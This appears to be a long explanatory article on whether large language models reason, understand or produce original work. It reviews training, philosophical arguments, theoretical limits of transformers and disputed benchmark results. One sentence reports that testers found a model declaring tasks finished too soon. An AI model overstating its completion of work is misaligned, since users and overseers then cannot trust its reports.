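# Can large language models do genuine intellectual work? The arguments and the evidence since 2022

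## What is being disputed, and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such a model available to the general public. Later models have written essays and software, passed professional exams and solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether any of this is genuine intellectual work. Some see reasoning and original analysis in it, while others think the models recombine what people had already written and the reader supplies the meaning.

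### Reasoning, originality, understanding

The phrase "genuine intellectual work" combines three separate questions: whether large language models reason, whether they produce original analysis, and whether they understand what they produce.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* defines reasoning plainly as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Philosophers have stricter and looser definitions. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a strict one from Paul Boghossian, which requires a reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion. If that requires beliefs, and language models have none, then they cannot reason, whatever problems they solve. Under a looser definition from Nicholas Shea, reasoning uses procedures that do not depend on their subject matter. The rule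 that takes "if A then B" and "A" to "B" works the same way whatever A and B are about, whereas completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words. Experiments can provide evidence of reasoning in this looser sense because such procedures should carry over to unfamiliar cases, and most of the research since 2022 has in effect tested for this.

An original analysis is neither in the model's sources nor a trivial variant of something there. New wording isn't enough, because language models constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. Originality is a property of the result, regardless of how it was reached. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote a program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the output was worthless, and a person had to pick out the few interesting results. Those few could be original even if the program did little reasoning.

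Understanding is harder to define, since people who disagree about it often disagree about what meaning is. If words get their meaning from a connection to things in the world, a system that has processed only text seems unlikely to understand them. But if a concept like "justice" gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, text may be enough.

The unit distance problem shows that a single result can lead to different answers about originality, reasoning and understanding. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs, among a given number of points in the plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. A general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the problem in May 2026 by combining two areas of mathematics in a way that mathematicians had hardly tried. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a frequent critic of claims about AI, discussed the result in Quanta Magazine's *Are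 We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She called it creative to bring two unexpected things together and get something that works. She was more guarded about reasoning, because she did not know how many wrong paths the model had gone down or how it had recognised the right one, and the case reminded her of Lenat's program. She also holds that the models learn and reason very differently from people, and her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) gives reasons to distinguish the appearance of understanding from the real thing. So she answers yes on originality and leaves the other two questions open. The steps of the proof are valid, but a single proof can't settle whether the procedure behind it would work as well on the next unfamiliar problem.

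### From one token to the next

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The split is based on letter statistics rather than grammar. The network then maps each number to a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the vector, which comes to encode how the token is used.

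Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. It passes the vectors through many layers, and in each layer an operation called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens in the context. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the passage, attention can strip out the animal. At the end the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

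P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Mitchell's example is the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, and the last layer gave "deserved" a score of 4, "expected" a score of 3 and "grapes" a score of −2. A function called softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score (54.6, 20.1 and 0.14) and divides each result by the total (74.8), giving probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Chatbots usually pick at random in proportion to the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

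This loop produces everything a language model writes, whether a limerick or a proof. The loop alone explains little about how the network computes its probabilities, and much of the dispute is about that computation.

### Training, in stages

In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Suppose the sentence above actually continued with "expected", to which the model had given a probability of 0.27. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.3. A probability of 0.9 would have reduced the error to about 0.1. A separate program calculates how each of the network's internal weights contributed to the error and adjusts them all to make "expected" a little more probable in that context. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about 175 billion weights, and a modern training collection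 often contains trillions of words.

The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training makes the model usable. Engineers first train it further on example requests paired with good responses. People then compare several of the model's responses to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

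Another form of post-training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, matters more for this dispute. It is used where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, so nobody has to write out an example solution. The language model produces many attempts, the program checks them, and training makes the token sequences in the successful attempts more probable. Unlike pretraining, which rewards a model for matching what people wrote, this method rewards it for reaching a correct answer by any route.

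Researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt asked them to "think step by step". Reasoning models are trained to do this without being asked. Before they answer, they write out a chain of thought, often a long one, and each new token depends on the text already written. The first reasoning model was OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on that year's AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The company's ordinary model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per question, but OpenAI plotted both on a logarithmic scale, which means that each further gain required multiplying the amount of computing.

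A reasoning model is still a language model underneath. *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) quotes a column by Mitchell explaining that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model on its own base model, V3. "There is no extra magic," Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine.

An agent is a language model in a loop with other software. It can search the web or run a program, and the results go back into its context before it writes the next step. Agents of this kind have changed software engineering since the autumn of 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus pairs a model with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Some of the credit for such a system's success belongs to the ordinary software that guides the model and catches its mistakes, as Kambhampati and Mitchell both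 point out. But by OpenAI's account, the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without Lean.

### Recombination, extrapolation and what a test score means

Sceptics often say that a model "just memorised" an answer, which can mean several things. Strictly, memorisation means reproducing a passage of training text, or the answer to a question that was in it. Models do some of this, but their capacity for it is limited, and they could not hold a conversation by looking up stored replies. The more serious charge is recombination, which means that the model joins and adapts pieces of training material without having a general method for the problem.

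Interpolation means handling cases close to the training examples, and extrapolation means handling cases unlike any of them. For a model trained on many sums of three-digit numbers, a new three-digit sum requires interpolation, while a sum of two forty-digit numbers requires extrapolation. A system that had learned to add column by column and carry would get both right, but one that relied on similarity to sums in its training would probably fail on the longer one. On the sceptical view that Millière and Buckner take most seriously, language models largely succeed at interpolation but do not extrapolate reliably.

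It is easy to say what counts as far from the training data for sums, but harder for most intellectual work. The companies do not publish their training data, and Mitchell doubts that transferring skill to a new area still has a clear meaning once a model has trained on nearly all existing mathematics. Distance also depends on how it is measured. The unit distance proof combined two fields that were surely both in the training text, so each half of the proof is close to known work, but the combination is not. It may be right to call this interpolation, but the same description would then apply to much of human mathematics.

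Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system scores on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell's example is a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It had partly learned to detect rulers, which doctors tend to place beside lesions that worry them, so its competence was much narrower than its score suggested. A system can also have an ability but fail the test for an incidental reason, such as an awkward answer format. Success or failure on a test therefore doesn't by itself show whether a system has the ability, but researchers on both sides have treated it as if it did.

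### The main positions

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, holds that language models produce text without meaning because they receive only form. Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the nickname "stochastic parrots" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), and Bender more recently called the models "synthetic text extruding machines" in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026). Floridi, Morley and colleagues come close to this view in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), which argues that models use learned associations to produce text that only looks like inference to an explanation.

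Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that language models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Mitchell thinks the models' abilities are real but unreliable, excellent on one problem and absent on a similar one. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would". *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes an intermediate view, arguing that the parrot description fitted the early models but does not adequately describe the reasoning models.

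These people contradict each other less than the tone of the debate suggests. Bender's claim is mainly about understanding, so a correct proof does not refute it. Kambhampati's claim is about how models produce their answers. He responded to the unit distance result with "We are in wondrous times" and kept his hypothesis. He and Bubeck do disagree directly, because they give incompatible accounts of what happens while the same kind of model works on the same kind of problem.

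### From 2022 to December 2026

Results about one generation of models often fail to hold for the next, so dates matter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023; both answered without a trained chain of thought, as did GPT-4o in 2024. Reasoning models began with o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. That summer, language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and from the autumn agents did a growing share of programming. The unit distance proof came in May 2026. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026) and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The successor's benchmark results were impressive, but early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon.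 Claude Fable 5.2, released the same month, had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were the two companies' leading public models at the start of December 2026.

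## Arguments from how the models are built and trained

Several of the best-known arguments about language models start from undisputed facts, chiefly that the models learn by predicting text, rather than from test results. They conclude that the models cannot have some ability, however good the output looks. Most date from 2020 to 2023, before the first reasoning models. If one of these arguments is sound, it should apply to GPT-6.2 Astra as well as to GPT-3, unless the newer training makes one of its premises false.

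### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, gave the most careful of these arguments in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. Their first premise is that a language pairs form with meaning. Form is what an observer can record, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between an expression and its communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to communicate and usually concerns something outside language. They write this relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent. Understanding e means finding the right i.

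The second premise is that a language model receives only the expressions, since it is trained to predict strings and the intents never appear in the data. The third is that no number of expressions is enough to work out the intents behind them. It follows that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn meaning.

A story supports the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, the octopus can simply praise them, since A will read sense into almost any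 friendly reply. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on defence, the octopus has none to give, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything. Bender has also cited evidence that infants do not learn a language from television or radio alone and need interaction with other people.

The octopus story has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got fluent but useless continuations. Current chatbots give sensible advice. A defender can correctly answer that the octopus overheard only two people chatting, whereas a model has processed the writings of hunters and zoologists, but in doing so concedes that text can carry much of what the octopus lacked.

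Bender and Koller made a concession that matters more now than it did in 2020. In another of their thought experiments, a system sees all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees one run. It then has to predict a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system equipped to interpret the tests could conceivably learn what the code means. They counted this as partial grounding, a link between the symbols and something beyond them. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives a model much more of this grounding. By the standard of the 2020 paper, a current model is no longer a pure learner from form in the case of code, but this does not extend to words for physical things, such as bears.

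Other critics reject the definition of meaning in the first premise. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) defends the view that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Their example, as Millière and Buckner recount it, is "perpetual motion machine", which people understand even though it refers to nothing. People use their concepts when they write, so text is rich evidence of how the concepts relate, and a model could learn those relations without contact with the world. An old problem with a simple version of this theory is that revising one belief might change the meaning of every word. It is also unclear whether statistical correlations between words amount to the inferential relations that the theory needs. Ned Block, the philosopher whose formulation Piantadosi and Hill draw on, also required connections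 to perception and action.

A different reply draws on Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers through a chain of use going back to an original naming. Someone who knows almost nothing about Aristotle, or has most of it wrong, can still refer to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can have that intention or needs it.

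Bender herself puts more weight on what speakers and listeners do together. In a 2026 lecture, she used a short exchange to show how little of a speaker's meaning is fixed by the words alone. A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B recommends the umbrella, and B protests, "I didn't say that." Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people have to work out what the writer must have been trying to convey in order to make sense of language. They do this by reflex, even when a machine produced the text, and so they imagine a mind that isn't there.

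This explains well why fluent prose persuades people, but the argument is weaker for mathematics. A proof in Lean is pure form. The program checks it by rules that concern only the symbols, and no reader has to supply anything.

### What the parrot metaphor claims

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender and colleagues, is mostly about whether language models can be too big. It discusses the environmental impact and financial cost of training them, and the overrepresentation of dominant views in web text. A short, famous passage describes a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, guided by probability and without reference to meaning. The paper adds that the resulting text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind.

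These claims have fared differently. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the passage sentence by sentence, sympathetically. He accepts the claim about intent, because a model has no message of its own to send and writes only in response to a prompt. The paper he is discussing gives as its reason that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio recognizes the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing exactly that. He answers that the text preserves the outward form of sharing thoughts without the intent.

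Salvaggio finds the 2021 paper's claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, since companies now adjust their models to human ratings and so fit the text to an imagined reader. The paper came out before this was the normal way to make a chatbot. As for a model of the world, he thinks the network has learned a picture of how people talk. Whether it has learned more is partly an empirical question, which researchers have since studied by examining networks' internal states.

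Two of the paper's four authors returned to the metaphor in 2026. One was Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell). In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that the metaphor was meant to name an error in logic, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that models that produce it are intelligent. Showing that this reasoning is faulty does not show that its conclusion is false.

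In her 2026 lecture, Bender likewise summarised the paper as a study of risks, including that synthetic text misleads people, and listed no tasks that a model could never do. Salvaggio reports in *On Flocks* that when he wrote that critics need not deny what the models do, Bender asked him whether he meant that the paper's authors had denied something. She still argues in her encyclopedia article that chatbots fundamentally only manipulate linguistic form. She proposes that when testers report "reasoning", they are reading it into the output of a system that models the distribution of word forms.

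*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the critique is refuted on some readings and still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined it clearly. That seems right. A mathematical proof produced by a model can't refute the claim that models lack communicative intent, but the unit distance result fits badly with the claim that they can only shuffle familiar passages.

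Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded to the "stochastic parrot" metaphor in 2022 by tweeting that he was one and so was everyone else. Bender replied in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*. She agreed that people reuse phrases and build on other people's ideas, but said they do so because the phrases are meaningful to them and they want to communicate something. Altman's joke still has some force against the objection that models only recombine existing material, since that objection would also apply to a good deal of human work.

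### From "trained to predict" to "can only predict"

Floridi and colleagues argue from the training task. A model asked who first walked on the Moon outputs "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most likely continuation in its training text, and on their account it has not consulted any facts about the landing. A model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. A model can therefore generate candidate explanations, but it does not test them against reality.

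Millière and Buckner call the step from "trained to predict tokens" to "does nothing but predict tokens" the redescription fallacy. One mistake is ignoring post-training, which optimises the model for other things, such as useful or correct answers. Another is treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring people who left descendants, but human brains can also do algebra.

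Arithmetic shows why predicting text may require more than word statistics. Suppose a page in the training collection contains "4,817 × 362 =". The right continuation is 1,743,754. That exact calculation may never have appeared before, so a network that can multiply will predict the page better than one that can't. Training therefore pushes the network towards learning to multiply, but doesn't guarantee that it will. GPT-3 got most products of two-digit numbers wrong when it had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Being trained to predict text therefore doesn't rule out reasoning, but what a network has actually learned remains an open question.

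The complaint that language models cannot test explanations holds for a model that answers from its weights alone, because it cannot observe the world. An agent can run an experiment in software and read the result. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that models can be augmented by other systems, but say that needing those systems proves the point. That doesn't seem to follow, since a chemist also needs instruments.

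Block argued in 1981 that good answers alone can't show that a system is intelligent. He imagined a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It looks up the conversation so far and returns the stored reply. Blockhead would pass any test of conversation within that length without working anything out, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system arrives at its replies.

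No real system could work like Blockhead, because it could not store enough replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, strings of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model has only billions or trillions of weights, so it must construct most of its replies by a procedure that needs far less storage. How general that procedure is remains open, and this is the point in dispute when critics charge that models only recombine their training text.

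### Chomsky's examples

Noam Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull brought an older argument to a wide audience with *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay in The New York Times in March 2023. They held that intelligence consists in explanation. Someone who drops an apple can describe what happens ("the apple falls") or predict it, but explaining it requires a principle such as gravity, which also covers what would happen in other cases and what could not happen. They argued that machine learning can only describe and predict. They added that people learn a grammar from little data and can learn only certain kinds of grammar, whereas the programs can learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as languages that are possible for them.

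One of their examples was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They suggested that a program might well take it to mean that John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with pairs like "John ate an apple" and "John ate". They did not report testing this, though it was easy to test. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT that week and got the correct interpretation. Later models also explain that John is the understood object of "talk to".

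A single sentence is weak evidence, especially one that linguists had discussed in print for decades. Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence by testing, for example, whether a model assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Millière and Buckner review many such studies, which have found that modern models track this kind of structure. In one, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were adjacent, and the models still applied the agreement rule correctly when many words separated them.

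In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim that language models learn every kind of language equally well, including impossible ones. They trained small GPT-2 models on English and on artificial languages made from it, some with shuffled words and some with rules that depended on counting positions, as no human grammar does. The models learned ordinary English more easily, so the claim was wrong for them, though they did learn parts of the artificial languages.

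Chomsky also argued that children hear too little speech to work out the right grammar unless something innate narrows the choice. This argument has held up better, since large language models train on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears and their success therefore does not refute it. But the argument concerns how people learn, and a system could learn quite differently and still do good work.

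The essay also quoted ChatGPT declining to take a moral position on transforming Mars for human habitation, and treated this as the indifference of a machine. OpenAI had trained the chatbot to avoid taking sides on such questions, so the reply showed more about the company's choices than about the limits of prediction. Asked about the essay's apple example, any current chatbot will supply the law of gravity and say what would happen without it, though Chomsky could fairly answer that it is repeating physics textbooks. He could not say that about a new proof, and a theorem states what must be true and what could not be, which is the kind of knowledge the essay said the models could not have.

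### Arguing from what people say about the models

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) starts from how people describe what chatbots do. People say, and mean literally, that a chatbot answered their question. Cappelen and Dever argue that this is good initial evidence that it did, because people are reliable in everyday life at recognising when someone has answered a question. They add that answering a question requires understanding it, having beliefs about the subject and intending to reply. On their view, whatever justifies saying that the chatbot answered therefore also justifies saying that it has this understanding and these beliefs and intentions, without looking inside the network.

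Bender's article describes the obvious counterexample, ELIZA, a simple program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning statements into questions, so "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that nobody who knew the program's rules would credit it with understanding, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversation with it.

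The ELIZA case shows that people readily see minds in conversation. It does less to weaken Cappelen and Dever's argument than it first seems, because ELIZA turned questions back on the user instead of answering them, while current models give answers that people can check and that are often right. But someone can accept that a model "answers" in this ordinary sense without accepting that it has a full set of beliefs and intentions, just as people say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum.

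Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in a comment in Nature in February 2026 that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They responded to the standard objections, including the charge that the models are only parroting. To the objection that the models have no bodies, they replied that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

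Bender objected to this in her lecture eight days later. She grouped it with a 2021 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then at Google, that compared language models to Deafblind people and drew on the writings of Helen Keller. In her view, such comparisons dehumanise disabled people by likening them, because of their disability, to something plainly not human. The essay also could not show that models resemble people in having inner lives and relationships, as its argument required.

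The Hawking example also has a logical gap. Hawking learned to speak as a child among other people, long before he lost his voice, so his case shows only that a person can keep and use intelligence with very little movement or speech. Bender and Koller had denied that a system could acquire intelligence from text alone, and the example does not show otherwise. The rest of the comment relies on evidence of what the models can do, which the example does not affect.

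### Three definitions of reasoning

Whether language models reason depends a good deal on how reasoning is defined. A model might read "The museum is closed on Mondays. Today is Monday" and conclude that the museum is closed today.

Boghossian's definition requires a reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion, so even here it rules out a model without beliefs. This objection does not apply if models have beliefs, as Cappelen and Dever argue. Many philosophers also think the definition is too demanding, because it excludes the reasoning that people do unconsciously and that some animals seem to do.

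Under Shea's definition, the subject matter should make no difference to the procedure. The model should therefore still get the answer right when the museum becomes a "blicket" and Monday becomes a made-up day. If it fails, it was relying on associations with museums and Mondays. The experimental evidence is mixed. People don't meet this standard perfectly either. Many accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models, which were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. A definition that required complete independence from subject matter every time would exclude most human reasoning.

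Cameron Buckner proposes a minimum standard for reasoning, meant to include flexible thinking in animals without language. An animal can meet it without formal logic or sentences in the head, by comparing a new situation with what it knows from experience, guided by a rule of thumb that suits its environment. A language model would qualify if it used procedures that respond to the structure of a problem and carry over to new cases, instead of activating memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. The museum question is too easy to show whether a model does this. A proof that was in nobody's training data is much better evidence, and under Buckner's standard it would be difficult to deny that the model that found it was reasoning.

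Buckner and Millière conclude that the case for reasoning is tenuous on the demanding definitions and increasingly supported on the naturalistic ones.

### What a transformer can compute

Some limits on the transformer have been proved mathematically and hold whatever text it is trained on. It processes each token through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Many operations within a layer run in parallel, but the number of sequential steps per token is the same whether a question has ten words or ten thousand.

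*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, shows that a transformer of fixed depth that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. The result assumes that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, while the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and can also detect whether a majority of their inputs are on. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort.

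Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and a list gives n swaps to carry out in order. Complexity theorists strongly suspect, but have not proved, that the problem of finding the final arrangement lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in a single pass for lists of every length.

Written steps remove this obstacle. The model can start with ABCDE, swap the first and third cups and write CBADE, then swap the third and fifth and write CBEDA. Each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so a fixed number of layers is enough. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved a general version. If the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, the steps add little computational power. With about as many steps as the input has tokens, a transformer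 can follow any process that has a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 arrangements of five cups. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume a small change to the standard transformer design. The proofs leave open whether real models use their written steps this way, which is a question for experiments on chain of thought.

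Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou found a more specific limit in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). Composing two functions means using the output of one as the input of the other. To name Ann's maternal grandmother from a list of facts about mothers, one finds Ann's mother and then finds that woman's mother. A single layer of attention has trouble because it has to gather its information all at once, before the first search has shown which second fact matters. Its only way out would be to pass along something about everybody, and its capacity is limited. For n people, a layer with H attention heads, vectors of length d and numbers of p bits must make errors on some lists once

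n log n > H(d + 1)p

This proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it applies only to a single layer. A second layer can look up the grandmother after the first has found the mother.

Such theorems, which sceptics sometimes cite as evidence that language models can't reason, support a much weaker conclusion because they concern the worst case and inputs of unlimited length. In the cups example, a system can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, halving the list each time, so a million swaps need only about 20 rounds. If each round takes a few layers, a network with a hundred layers is deep enough for any list a person is likely to type in, even though no fixed depth is enough for all lists. Worst-case theorems also don't establish how common the hard cases are. For example, finding the shortest delivery route is intractable in the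 worst case for every known method, but companies plan good routes every day.

People face a similar limit. Hardly anyone could follow two hundred swaps in their head at a glance, but with pencil and paper the task is just tedious. Nobody treats the need for paper as evidence that people can't reason. A language model agent can similarly write a short program to track the swaps.

The encouraging theorems call for as much caution as the discouraging ones, because they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theory did not rule out multiplying two-digit numbers in a single step, but GPT-3 usually got the answers wrong.

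## Exam and benchmark scores

Most researchers have used tests to find out what training has taught the models. Some of the best-known early results did not hold up under closer examination. But scores kept rising, and by late 2026 the leading models were close to perfect on several tests that researchers had designed to be too hard for them.

### The headline claims of 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a news item from Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers behind the test, reported that GPT-4 scored 75%, compared with a human average of 68%.

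On the exam's own scale GPT-4 got about 298 points out of 400. Turning that into a percentile requires a group of people to compare it with, and the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that 298 comes close to the 90th percentile on charts for exams held in February. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois the median February score was about 264, against 282 in July. Other comparison groups gave GPT-4 a lower percentile:

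| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The figures for first-timers and for people who passed are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve, and Martínez's abstract gives 48 instead of 45. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the grading of the essays. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* If the reported score is right, GPT-4 still passed, but mainly because of its multiple-choice answers. On the essays, which are closer to what lawyers write, it scored below about 85% of those who passed.

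In the same month, Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, and his colleagues suggested in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete version of a system with general intelligence. According to Wired's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), they relied on GPT-4's standardised test results and the range of its abilities, from simple drawings to complex code, and were candid about its failures. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, called the claim silly, arguing that it was so open to interpretation that a calculator might qualify. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper showed interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims".

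For its own counterexample, Wired asked ChatGPT for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. Only four of the ten answers had "k" in that position, and one of those was "Bekind", which is not a word. Current models routinely do much of what the Microsoft researchers showed, so their examples were not flukes. Marcus's complaint still holds, because nobody had said what result would count against the claim.

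Critics discredited the third claim within days. In June 2023 Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,550 questions from the courses that MIT requires for its degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that GPT-4, with the right prompting, correctly answered every question in a test set without images. Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, examined the data and found that the prompts often gave the answer away, because they included similar questions with solutions as examples, some nearly identical to the question being asked. Wccftech, a technology news site, described another flaw. The program compared each answer with the recorded correct one and tried a different prompt if they differed, so random guessing would eventually succeed on a question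 with four options.

The students reran the questions without these aids. Of the first 96 they graded, GPT-4 got about 58% right and 32% wrong, a remarkable result for 2023 but far below 100%. One of the authors withdrew the paper on 24 June, and the notice mentions only a lack of permission to release the data. iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), summarising a report in The Chronicle of Higher Education, adds that one of the MIT professors on the paper said instructors had never permitted the use of their course materials.

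### Emergent abilities

Another early dispute was about how abilities appear as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic, a standard example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost every long sum wrong, while the largest got many right.

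Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in benchmark scores usually come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. That is about 0.1% for p = 0.5, 35% for p = 0.9 and 90% for p = 0.99. A model that improves steadily on single tokens therefore seems to gain the ability suddenly. Counting wrong tokens instead gives averages of 5, 1 and 0.1 per answer, and most of the jump disappears. Small tests exaggerate the jump, because a model with an accuracy of 0.1% will most likely score zero on a hundred questions.

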